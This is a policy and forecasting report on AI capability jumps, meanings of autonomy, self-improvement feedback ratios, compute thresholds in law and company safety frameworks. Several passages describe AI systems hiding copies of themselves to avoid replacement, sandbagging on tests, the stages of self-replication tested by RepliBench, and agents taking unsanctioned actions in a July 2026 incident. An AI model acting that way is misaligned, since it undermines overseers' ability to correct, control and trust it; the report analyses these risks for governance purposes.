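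The record of recent methods supports this objection in part. The first reasoning models gave a compute-equivalent gain of roughly tenfold, which is about one year's growth in effective compute at the recent rate. The transformer's estimated 77-fold gain at 2017 compute levels would equal less than two years' growth. Both were important discoveries, but neither was large enough to make a distant ability immediately achievable. A method that enabled an ability no amount of compute could have produced without it would be different, and past gains are little help in estimating how likely such a discovery is.

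Even if discovering a new method requires a large trial, putting it to use may not take long. The largest known training run used only a small fraction of the world's AI computing power. Most of the other chips are busy, but their owners could reassign some of them if the new method were valuable enough. The need for large trials makes a large overhang in training less likely, but it doesn't remove the capacity to run many copies of the trained model.

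### What forecasters can predict

Developers can predict a model's average error well. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had forecast the model's final prediction error from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted the model's success rate on a set of programming problems from runs that used at most a thousandth, but warned that some abilities remained hard to predict.

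Compounding explains part of the difference. A forecaster who expects 99.5 per cent reliability per step when the true figure is 99.9 per cent is wrong by less than half a percentage point. On a task of 1,000 steps, however, that forecaster will expect a success rate of 0.7 per cent and observe 37 per cent. People who attribute most jumps to scoring can forecast well where they know a task's steps and can measure reliability on each one. For most abilities that concern governments and developers, nobody yet has such a breakdown.

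Believing that the jumps are real does not make it much easier to predict the scale at which they will occur. Past jumps show that an ability may appear within one increase in scale, but not which increase it will be. Zhao and colleagues suggest forecasting the chance that a training run produces the ability separately from how well the model performs if it does. Estimating that chance takes many runs, which developers can afford only for small models.

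When forecasting the date a new ability will appear, uncertainty about how much compute it requires usually matters more than how suddenly it appears. If a forecaster can only narrow the required compute to a 100-fold range, even an ability that appears in a single step could arrive at any time within a window of about two years, assuming effective compute keeps growing at its recent rate.

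## What autonomy means and whether it has a critical level

Forecasters must specify which ability matters before they can predict when it will arrive. In discussions of AI risk, that ability is often autonomy, but people use the word for at least four properties, and a system can have one without the others. Many also expect autonomy to have a critical level, above which a system's behaviour changes in kind. Researchers have defined such a level for some feedback processes as the point where opposing effects balance, which does not correspond to any particular model size or degree of intelligence.

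### Four senses of autonomy

*Unaided work* means finishing a long task without human help, which is roughly what METR's time horizon measures. *Unapproved action* means acting without a person's consent to each step. This depends mainly on permissions, since the same model can be set up to ask before every purchase or to buy without asking. *Self-maintenance* means that a system keeps itself running, or makes copies of itself, without anyone arranging it. An AI model would have to find and pay for computers to run on. *Unauthorised ends* are goals that nobody responsible for the system gave it. An agent that hides a copy of its own files to avoid replacement is pursuing such a goal, but one that deletes the wrong files by mistake is not.

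| System | Unaided work | Unapproved action | Self-maintenance | Unauthorised ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer virus | Only a fixed routine | Yes | Copies itself | None beyond its author's |
| Aircraft autopilot | Hours of flight | Small corrections | No | No |
| Chess program | A whole game | Moves on a board | No | No |
| Coding agent under review | A full day's work | No, if a person approves each change | No | Possible, though review may catch it |
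| Many weak agents together | More than any one could do | Depends on permissions | Possible, if they restart one another | Possible, even if no single agent has the goal |

A computer virus needs very little ability. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers, far more disruption than he had intended. The program copied itself without approval but had no goal beyond his instructions. Whether its ends were unauthorised depends on whose authority counts, because Morris chose to release it without the consent of the computers' owners.

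Autopilots and chess programs are capable but cause little concern. An autopilot constantly corrects an aircraft's course without human input, but the crew chooses the destination and can switch the autopilot off. A chess program can beat any human player, but its moves change nothing outside the game.

A coding agent can work unaided all day and still need someone's approval before its changes go into use. That approval is a weaker safeguard if the agent produces more code than people can read. According to Anthropic figures cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, each engineer added about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Unless review time grew as much, each line received less attention. An agent can therefore come close to acting without approval even if nobody changes its permissions.

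Tests that examine one agent at a time can understate what a group of agents can do. If each of 100 agents has a 1 per cent chance of finding a security flaw, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is 63 per cent, and that agent can then tell the others.

### Published scales

Since 2023 researchers have proposed several scales of AI autonomy, which mostly describe how much a system does without help or approval. Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an early one that year, ranging from AI as a tool to AI as a fully autonomous agent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which surveys such scales, explains that Morris and her colleagues suggest higher levels of autonomy will come with progress towards AGI.

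*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, notes that the field has no standard way to measure autonomy. The lowest level of its own scale is a system that can do a single automated task, and the next is one that can do a range of them. The highest is a system that performs all tasks without oversight or control. Because the lower levels depend on what a system can do and the highest also depends on a lack of supervision, a very able system under close supervision has no obvious place on the scale.

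Other researchers separate ability from supervision. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), the level depends on the user's role, which ranges from directing the work to only observing it. Its example is a hypothetical agent asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The paper describes how a developer could build this agent at each of five levels without changing the model's ability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) uses one scale for what an agent can do and another for what an organisation allows. It notes that organisations may want a different number of levels, which suggests that the boundaries are conventions rather than points at which behaviour changes.

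Greater autonomy can also require an extra ability. The agent halfway up the scale in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) decides for itself when to hand control back to a person, so it must recognise when it can't handle a situation. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) emphasises the drawback for users, who give up more control as the system becomes more autonomous.

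An AI system's permissions can increase quickly without any new ability. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI systems to financial tools and sorted them into five levels by what they let a system do. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new interfaces increasingly let AI systems carry out actions such as transferring assets, with the sharpest rise in the final month of that period.

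### Von Neumann, Turing and Good

The idea of a critical level is much older than these scales. In lectures in 1948 and 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another machine as complex as itself. Machine tools usually make things simpler than themselves, but organisms produce offspring as complex as themselves, and evolution has produced more complex ones. He proposed that automata (machines that follow fixed rules) below a certain level of complexity can produce only simpler automata, while those above it can produce automata as complex as themselves or more complex. He gave no figure for this level and admitted that his notion of complexity was vague.

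However, he designed a machine that would be above it. The machine contains a description of itself, a constructor that builds whatever a description specifies, and a copier that duplicates descriptions. The constructor builds a new machine, and the copier gives it a copy of the description. If an accidental change in the description does no harm, the next generation inherits it, so the machines can in principle become more complex over time.

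Alan Turing's 1950 article *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* compares a mind to an atomic pile, an early type of nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. Turing thought that most human minds were subcritical, producing on average less than one idea in reply to each idea presented to them, and that a few were supercritical and could develop one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical, but had no proof either way.

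Whether a nuclear pile becomes critical depends on its size, shape and materials, and on the control rods that absorb neutrons. Together, these determine how many further fissions each fission causes, and that number must exceed one for the reaction to grow. In Chicago in 1942, the operators of the first pile started a self-sustaining reaction by pulling out a control rod, without making the pile any larger.

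In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good put the critical level at a machine that can design better machines. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, Good reasoned that this machine could design a better one, and he concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow.

The conclusion needs a further premise about how large the improvements are. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, which designs one that is 5 per cent better, and the gain halves each time. Every machine is better than its designer, but none is more than about 21 per cent better than the first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the same objection to Good's argument, that an explosion may not follow if improvements become harder to find.

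### Simpler machines that copy themselves

Von Neumann worked out his machine on a grid of cells. Each cell could be in one of 29 states and changed according to the states of its neighbours. In 1968 Edgar Codd designed a machine that could build other machines and copies of itself on a grid with only eight states per cell. The pattern he needed was enormous, so whether he lowered von Neumann's critical level depends on whether complexity means the number of states per cell or the number of cells in the pattern.

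In 1984 Christopher Langton found a much simpler self-copying machine by dropping the requirement that it also be able to build other things, which he saw no need for. He required only that the machine use its description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as data to copy, which excludes trivial cases such as a growing crystal. A loop of 86 cells met this requirement, and John Byl later found a smaller one.

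| Self-copying pattern | Cells at the start | Steps to make a copy | What it can build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann's design, as Nobili and Pesavento completed it in 1995 | About 152,000, mostly description | 63 billion | Itself and many other patterns |
| Langton's loop, 1984 | 86 | 151 | Only itself |
| Byl's loop, 1989 | 12 | 25 | Only itself |

All three patterns produce machines as complex as themselves. If that is the only requirement, the critical level is no higher than 12 cells. If the machine must also build other machines and pass on improvements, the known examples are thousands of times larger. Von Neumann's design meets this stricter requirement only in principle, because almost any change breaks the machine.

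The level of ability an AI needs to self-replicate likewise depends on what it is required to do. A few lines of code can copy a model's files to another disk. Renting a computer and starting the copy there takes more ability, and keeping it running while people try to remove it takes more still. Judging whether AI is close to the level for self-replication requires first choosing which of these tasks is meant.

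### A ratio with a critical value of one

Economists have written down a critical value for the process Good described, in which AI improves the algorithms behind AI. A common model takes the equation for algorithmic progress that Whitfill and colleagues used to forecast time horizons and replaces experimental compute with total research input, R, which also includes staff and AI assistance:

growth of A = constant × Rᵐ / Aⁿ

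As before, algorithmic efficiency, A, settles into growth m/n times as fast as research input. Researchers can therefore estimate this ratio, r, from past data:

**r = m/n = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research input**

If AI systems did all the research on a fixed number of chips, their research input would depend on their own efficiency. The simplest assumption is that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research. R is then proportional to A, and the model becomes

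growth of A = constant × A^(m − n)

If r is above 1, m is larger than n and growth speeds up as A rises. If r is below 1, growth slows. Suppose n is 1 and the first doubling of A takes six months. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before, and the formula gives infinitely many doublings in just under four years. Physical limits would end the process long before that. With r at 0.8, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the one before, and the tenth takes about 21 months.

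*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar ratio, which compares how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how much harder the next improvement becomes. The critical value is again 1, and it need not correspond to any particular level of ability. A laboratory with a large budget can progress quickly while the ratio is below 1, and a laboratory just above 1 may at first show no unusual acceleration. The ratio can fall back below 1 as easy improvements run out.

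Burtsev's model includes the delay before an improvement yields a better research tool. If this delay is six months and each improvement leads to another 1.5 times as large, the effect grows at most 2.25-fold a year, however many researchers the laboratory hires.

Several laboratories can also exceed the critical value together when none does alone. In a hypothetical example with two laboratories, each improvement leads to further improvements 0.7 times as large at the laboratory that made it and 0.4 times as large at its rival, which copies or learns from it. Each laboratory's own feedback would die out alone, but with both effects combined, each round of improvements is 1.1 times as large as the last. A laboratory that measured only its own feedback would wrongly conclude that progress was not sustaining itself.

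### How strong the feedback is now

More efficient algorithms may not increase research input proportionally. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, therefore multiplies r by the gain in ability from more efficient algorithms and by the gain in research effort from more able AI. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product exceeds 1.

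The economists measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the combined benchmark scale of Ho and colleagues. They set r at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research input each grew about threefold a year. They estimate that the index rises by 6.5 points when efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The product exceeds 1 only if each index point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

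The economists estimate that the actual gain in productivity was about 9 per cent per point. They get this figure by spreading a fourfold gain over the 16 points by which Claude Opus 4.8 outscores Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive, and in a 2026 survey Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. At 9 per cent per point, the product of the three quantities is a little under 0.6. Crossing the critical value would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points. The economists think the staff's estimate is very likely too high, so the feedback is probably weaker still. But they also expect the gain per point to be rising, which an average over more than a year would hide.

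The result depends heavily on r. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho estimated in his February survey, and research input still triples, r is about 2.1 and the required gain falls to 7 per cent per point. The estimated 9 per cent would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But Ho's rate may be too high for progress at the frontier, and research input may have grown faster recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. The present evidence favours feedback below the critical value, but only narrowly.

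Two of the economists, Whitfill and Cunningham, call the calculation very loose in their summary for METR (2026) and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports that other specialists disagree just as widely. In a METR survey from August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) gave 8 per cent.

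Feedback above the critical value could also be brief. If training has two equally expensive parts and AI can improve only one, efficiency only doubles even if that part becomes free. AI might also become much better at improving algorithms, where results are easy to check, without becoming much better at other work. On the other hand, r leaves out the feedback that occurs because better AI earns more revenue, which developers can spend on chips.

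### Correcting r for fixed compute

Past estimates of r come from years when compute grew quickly, but an acceleration driven by software alone would have nearly constant compute. Improvements that depend on scale, such as the transformer, therefore inflate these estimates.

Davidson (*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, 26 November 2026) shows how to correct for this. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3-fold. But the 2026 methods were run with three times as much compute. To correct for that, the company should also train a model with the 2026 methods at 10²⁵ FLOP and calculate how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match it. If they would need 2.5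 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain at constant compute is only 2.5-fold.

On a logarithmic scale, this correction lowers the growth of efficiency, and therefore r, by about a quarter. An estimate of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9, crossing the critical value. Davidson nevertheless expects the real error to be small, because he thinks companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute grows much less over a few months than over a year.

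The correction is much larger when the comparison covers a longer period. Forethought reports figures from Gundlach and colleagues in which required compute halved about every seven months between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew, but would have halved only every 13 months if compute had stayed fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Using the slower rate would nearly halve r. Davidson's argument is convincing if companies often make such comparisons, but that is a guess, and he asks the companies to publish the data.

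Fixed compute might also make new methods harder to discover. In an earlier forum post, Davidson pointed out that researchers may have found easy improvements at each new scale of hardware because nobody had looked there before. This led him to lower his median estimate of r, which he had already reduced to about 3 for another reason. Forethought notes that the same reasoning can raise r. If a future acceleration starts with far more compute than is available today, researchers may have access to better methods than any now in existence.

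### Why ability alone does not fix the danger point

A value of r above 1 would mean that AI progress was speeding itself up. It would not show that any AI system was pursuing unauthorised ends, and a system could pursue such ends while r was far below 1. Whether a system becomes dangerous depends on its ability, its inclination to do harm, its permissions, the number of copies and the safeguards around it.

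An invented example with two models shows how these factors combine. Each model runs a million times a day.

| Factor | More able model, tight controls | Less able model, loose controls |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per day | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share of runs in which it attempts something harmful | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that it has the necessary permissions | 1% | 50% |
| Chance that it is able to succeed | 90% | 10% |
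| Chance that safeguards fail to stop it | 1% | 20% |
| Harmful successes | About one every three years | One a day |

The less able model causes about 1,100 times as much harm. Running ten times as many copies of either model would multiply its total harm by ten. A regulator who ranked the two models by size, training compute or benchmark score would worry more about the less harmful one.

Multiplying the factors in this way assumes that they are independent, which is doubtful. A more able model may be better at evading safeguards, and people may give it more permissions because it is more useful. Danger would then rise faster than ability, but the rate would still depend on developers' and users' choices.

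AISI's tests provide some evidence that safeguards don't improve automatically with ability. Models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in their resistance to attacks. For certain kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model's safeguards as those of a model released six months earlier. AISI attributes such differences mostly to how much work developers put into safeguards.

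Permissions also mattered in a real incident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters.

### What ability can rule out

Ability still has a special role because it is necessary for harm. If a model cannot carry out a harmful act, the product in the table is zero, whatever its permissions and however many copies are running. Tests of ability can therefore establish a level below which a particular danger is negligible. Ability is also easier to test than inclination, since an evaluator can instruct the model to attempt the task.

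This is a good argument for testing ability, but it does not establish that autonomy has a critical level. The ability needed differs from one danger to another, as the simple program that Morris released in 1988 shows. It also depends on the whole system, not just the model. AISI found that additional software for planning and using tools raised the success rate on programming tasks by almost 40 per cent in late 2024, so a test without such software can miss abilities that will be available to users.

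A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI confirmed that models can do this when told to. It searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that models had done so spontaneously and found none, but its method relied partly on models writing out their intentions.

A limit based on ability also stops being useful once models pass it. A model's failure on a test can rule out a danger, but once models succeed, the risk depends on what they are inclined to do, what they are permitted to do, how many copies are running and what safeguards are in place. AISI's work on self-replication illustrates this shift.

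### AISI's tests of self-replication

AISI divides self-replication into four stages: obtaining the model's files, obtaining computers, starting a copy on them and keeping it running. Its RepliBench test contains simplified tasks from each stage, such as passing a financial company's identity checks or buying computing time from a cloud provider. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the 20 tasks. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time on the same tasks.

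In 2023 these results were a fairly strong reason to dismiss the danger. By 2025 they no longer were, but they still did not show that models could replicate in the real world. The best models were good at obtaining money and computers but struggled to start copies and keep them running. In a real attempt, a model would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had a 60 per cent chance of success at each of four independent stages, its chance of completing them all would be only 13 per cent, although it would do better if it could retry failed steps.

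AISI also warns that a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate outside the test or would try to spontaneously. Its report, which covers models released up to October 2025, found no evidence of spontaneous attempts. The scores are probably out of date, because METR's longest measured time horizon more than quadrupled between August 2025 and the spring of 2026.

Even a model that could complete every stage would spread only if each copy set up, on average, more than one other before someone removed it. Suppose a copy can set up another every eight days. If defenders take ten days to remove each copy, each sets up 1.25 others on average and the number of copies grows. If they take six days, each sets up 0.75 and the copies die out, even though the model's capabilities are the same.

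## Thresholds set in advance by law and by developers

Lawmakers and AI companies want precautions in place before a dangerous model exists, so they have to decide in advance what will trigger those precautions. Lawmakers mostly choose an amount of training compute, while companies mostly choose *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they plan stronger safeguards. Both kinds of trigger have dated quickly. Developers can now get far more ability from the amounts of compute named in law than they could in 2023, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all rewritten their thresholds for autonomy.

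### The legal figures in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Regulators presume that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold that was still in the law on 27 July 2026 (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). Developers of such models must notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine developers until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

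In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Developers of models above it had to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but states have kept its main threshold. California's SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶ operations, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the total includes later fine-tuning. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* has the same threshold in its engrossed text, the version approved by the chamber where a bill begins.

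Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). One proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The European and American thresholds differ by a factor of ten. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs grow that much in about 17 months, so the gap does not necessarily reflect a serious disagreement about risk.

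### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defence of these figures in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk, and they want regulators to use it only to decide which models to examine. A model above the threshold would go through tests and a risk assessment, and the results would determine its safeguards. The EU similarly requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks, although passing that number doesn't itself make a platform dangerous.

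Compute is a practical basis for thresholds set in advance. A developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas tests of ability have to wait until there is a model to test. It is easy to calculate, and a company that rents out chips can confirm the total without seeing the model. Training costs rise with compute, so the rules fall on developers that can afford to comply. Evading the threshold is also hard, because a developer that cuts its compute to stay below it will generally get a weaker model.

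In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) calls the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". None of the policies explains why it uses 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. Some known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private training data, grow with model size but appear in models far below either threshold. The thresholds therefore rest on a belief that new dangers will appear at larger scales, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Hooker also objects that the laws don't specify well enough how to count operations.

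Her other evidence is that small models often beat much larger ones. For example, Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. But the laws count FLOP, not parameters. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token of text. Meta trained the small model on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion, which gives

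Llama 3 8B: 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² ≈ 7 × 10²³ FLOP

Falcon 180B: 6 × 180 × 10⁹ × 3.5 × 10¹² ≈ 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The better model therefore used about a fifth of the compute. That supports Hooker's point, but much less strongly than the parameter counts do.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misdescribes how the laws use compute, and they are largely right. Under the AI Act, a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the systemic-risk category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. A poorly chosen threshold therefore does limited damage, because regulators can correct mistakes in both directions.

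Her criticism applies more strongly to the American rules. California defines a frontier model by its compute, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations falls outside the definition even if it is as capable as one that qualifies. A regulator who relies on compute alone should set the threshold low and accept a good deal of unnecessary testing. Testing a harmless model takes up some of the developer's time, but nobody is required to examine a dangerous model that the threshold misses.

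### How the ability at a fixed figure changes

Suppose a lawmaker in 2023 chose 10²⁵ FLOP because models trained with that much compute were beginning to cause concern. If better methods cut the required compute threefold each year, then after three years a developer can reach the same ability with

10²⁵ / 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP

A new model trained with exactly 10²⁵ FLOP will be as capable as one that would have needed 27 times as much compute in 2023, or 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The legal threshold is unchanged, but it now corresponds to a level of capability that in 2023 would have required more compute than even the American threshold. Published rates of algorithmic progress vary widely, so the table repeats the calculation for three of them.

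| Yearly fall in required compute | Compute needed in 2026 for the ability of a 10²⁵ FLOP model of 2023 | A 10²⁵ FLOP model of 2026, in compute with 2023 methods |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 3× | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 10× | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁸ FLOP |

The higher rates mostly describe how few resources developers need to catch up with existing models, so they deserve more weight here than in a forecast of when a new ability will arrive. A regulator worried about an ability that already exists wants to know how soon a developer below the threshold will have it too.

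Catching up also becomes practical for many more organisations. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a cluster of 1,000 H100 chips needs about 290 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP but only 11 days to perform 3.7 × 10²³. A regulator must track only a handful of companies at the higher figure, but at the lower one the list could include universities and start-ups.

Distillation can speed this up further. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that developers who train a small model to imitate a larger one may get comparable abilities while staying below the threshold. A recital in the AI Act, which guides how the Act is interpreted, suggests counting the compute spent on generating synthetic training data. That would include the compute used to run the larger model, but not the usually far greater amount used to train it.

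### Inference and post-training

A developer can also make a model more able after the training that the law measures. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests a rule of thumb for models that spend more compute on each task:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of training compute + 0.7 × extra orders of inference compute

If someone gives a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP 10,000 times the usual compute for a task, the four extra orders of magnitude count as 2.8, a weight of 0.7. The model then performs roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, although its training compute is a tenth of the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The evidence behind the rule puts the weight anywhere between 0.5 and 1, so the equivalent training compute could be anywhere from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

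Such a large increase is too expensive for everyday use. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer with 10,000 times the compute costs $100. That is too much to pay for drafting an email but cheap for finding a serious flaw in widely used software, and a person who wants to do harm may need only a few good answers. The main limit is technical. Ord notes that many methods stop improving a model's answers beyond a certain amount of inference compute, although developers have been raising that limit quickly.

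Adding inference compute to the legal total would not solve the problem, because the total would then depend on how someone uses the model, and the same model could cross the threshold without being changed. Ord considers a second, lower training threshold for models trained to use extra inference compute well, but he concedes that this would make the rules more complicated and the boundary less clear.

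Compute thresholds can also miss improvements made after the main training phase. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended leaving post-training out of the compute count. Fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as the main training phase, and at most about 14 per cent in the large models they knew of, so counting it seemed hardly worth the effort. Yet they also cited estimates that post-training techniques could improve a model as much as a five- to 20-fold increase in training compute. To allow for later improvements, they suggested that regulators set the threshold about ten times lower than otherwise.

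Their recommendation is less suitable now. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, find that a growing share of improvement comes from techniques that developers apply after initial training. The California law, which counts fine-tuning, handles this better. But even a full count of compute can miss large gains, because a post-training technique can add a lot of ability while using little compute.

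### Which way should the figure move?

A regulator who knew the exact rate of algorithmic progress still could not tell from it whether to raise or lower the threshold. To keep the threshold at the same level of ability, the regulator would lower it as methods improved. But better methods and cheaper chips also bring more developers within reach of any given threshold, and most of them are smaller than the companies lawmakers had in mind, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler discuss both pressures, and add that a fixed level of ability may become less dangerous if society learns to defend against it.

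Three reasonable principles for setting a compute threshold give values for 2026 that differ by a factor of up to about 135. A threshold meant to capture models as capable as a 10²⁵ FLOP model from 2023 would now be about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, if the compute required for that capability has fallen threefold a year. A threshold meant to keep the law predictable would stay at 10²⁵ FLOP. Heim and Koessler mention a moving threshold one order of magnitude below the largest training run, which would now be about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP if Grok 4, the largest known run, is really the largest.

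The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which supports a threshold that moves with the frontier. In 2024 only a few models were above the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and it captured the frontier well. Grok 4 used 50 times as much compute, so the same threshold now covers models well behind the leaders. Heim and Koessler had described setting a threshold that far below the frontier as a very cautious choice. The EU now has such a threshold because training compute has grown, although nobody chose to make it that cautious.

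The Act requires the Commission to update the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art. According to Bertuzzi (2026), experts and EU governments had urged an update by April 2026, but the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for an update. Heim and Koessler find the mention of hardware confusing. Cheaper chips let more developers afford 10²⁵ FLOP, but they don't change what a model trained with that much compute can do.

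Waiting makes oversight harder because the number of models above the threshold grows at an increasing rate. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 will exceed 10²⁶. A regulator with enough staff to study ten models closely can't do the same for 165, and routine inspections are less likely to find problems.

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a percentile of the models released each year, and would combine compute with other measures in an index of risk. A percentile adjusts automatically to growth, but a developer couldn't know before training whether its model would be covered, because that would depend on what its rivals released. A percentile also selects the same share of models each year, regardless of how dangerous they are.

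Legislatures move slowly compared with these trends. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the law's definitions, starting by 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). A proposal in Congress would stop states from passing certain AI rules for three years. The Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". At the rates used above, required compute falls 27-fold in that time and the largest training run grows 125-fold.

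### What companies promise to watch for

Compute is a poor measure of what a model can do, so Heim and Koessler want ability tests to replace it once a model has crossed the compute threshold. Companies have been specifying which abilities they would test for. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and most of these commitments are voluntary.

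The table compares how three companies defined levels for AI research and for autonomy in 2025. Anthropic replaced its version in February 2026.

| Framework | AI research | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025 versions | Full automation of an entry-level remote researcher's work; at a higher level, two years of past progress within one year | A checkpoint at software tasks that take a person two to eight hours |
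| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | High: as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated research, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | No fixed level; long-range autonomy and self-replication remain subjects of research |
| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, February 2025 | Progress about twice as fast as in 2020–2024, or full automation of any AI research team at comparable cost | Enough awareness of its situation, and enough stealth, to undermine human control |

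All three companies had earlier treated self-replication or general autonomy as a danger level in its own right. Anthropic's 2023 policy defined its next level of safeguards partly by early signs that a model could replicate itself. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework described a model that acquires resources and uses them to run copies of itself. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had levels for "model autonomy". Each company dropped or replaced this trigger between October 2024 and April 2025.

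OpenAI made the clearest change. It limited its firm commitments to "tracked categories", which still included AI self-improvement, along with biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity. It put long-range autonomy and self-replication in a second group, which it would study but for which it had not settled on the levels that should trigger safeguards. This was a fair response to the difficulty of defining autonomy, which can mean anything from working unaided for long periods to pursuing goals nobody set. It also meant that a model could become much more autonomous without crossing any threshold in that part of the framework.

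The thresholds for AI research are more precise, but they depend on a baseline rate of progress that nobody knows well. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so a threshold of two years of progress in one year meant growth of roughly 1,000-fold. With the later estimate of 10.7-fold a year, the same definition would require only about 115-fold growth.

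METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, conducted from inside the company, could not settle whether the rate of progress had doubled. It estimated that benchmark scores were improving 1.5 to 2.8 times as fast as before, and a threshold at twice the earlier rate falls almost in the middle of that interval. This was not a formal test of any framework, because benchmark scores are not the same as effective compute and the companies chose earlier baselines.

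### Retesting as effective compute grows

A company also has to decide when to test, because models improve during training and a test only at the end could come months after a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's 2023 policy required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. At 10.7-fold growth a year, a fourfold increase takes about seven months. Google DeepMind's first framework aimed to test after every sixfold increase.

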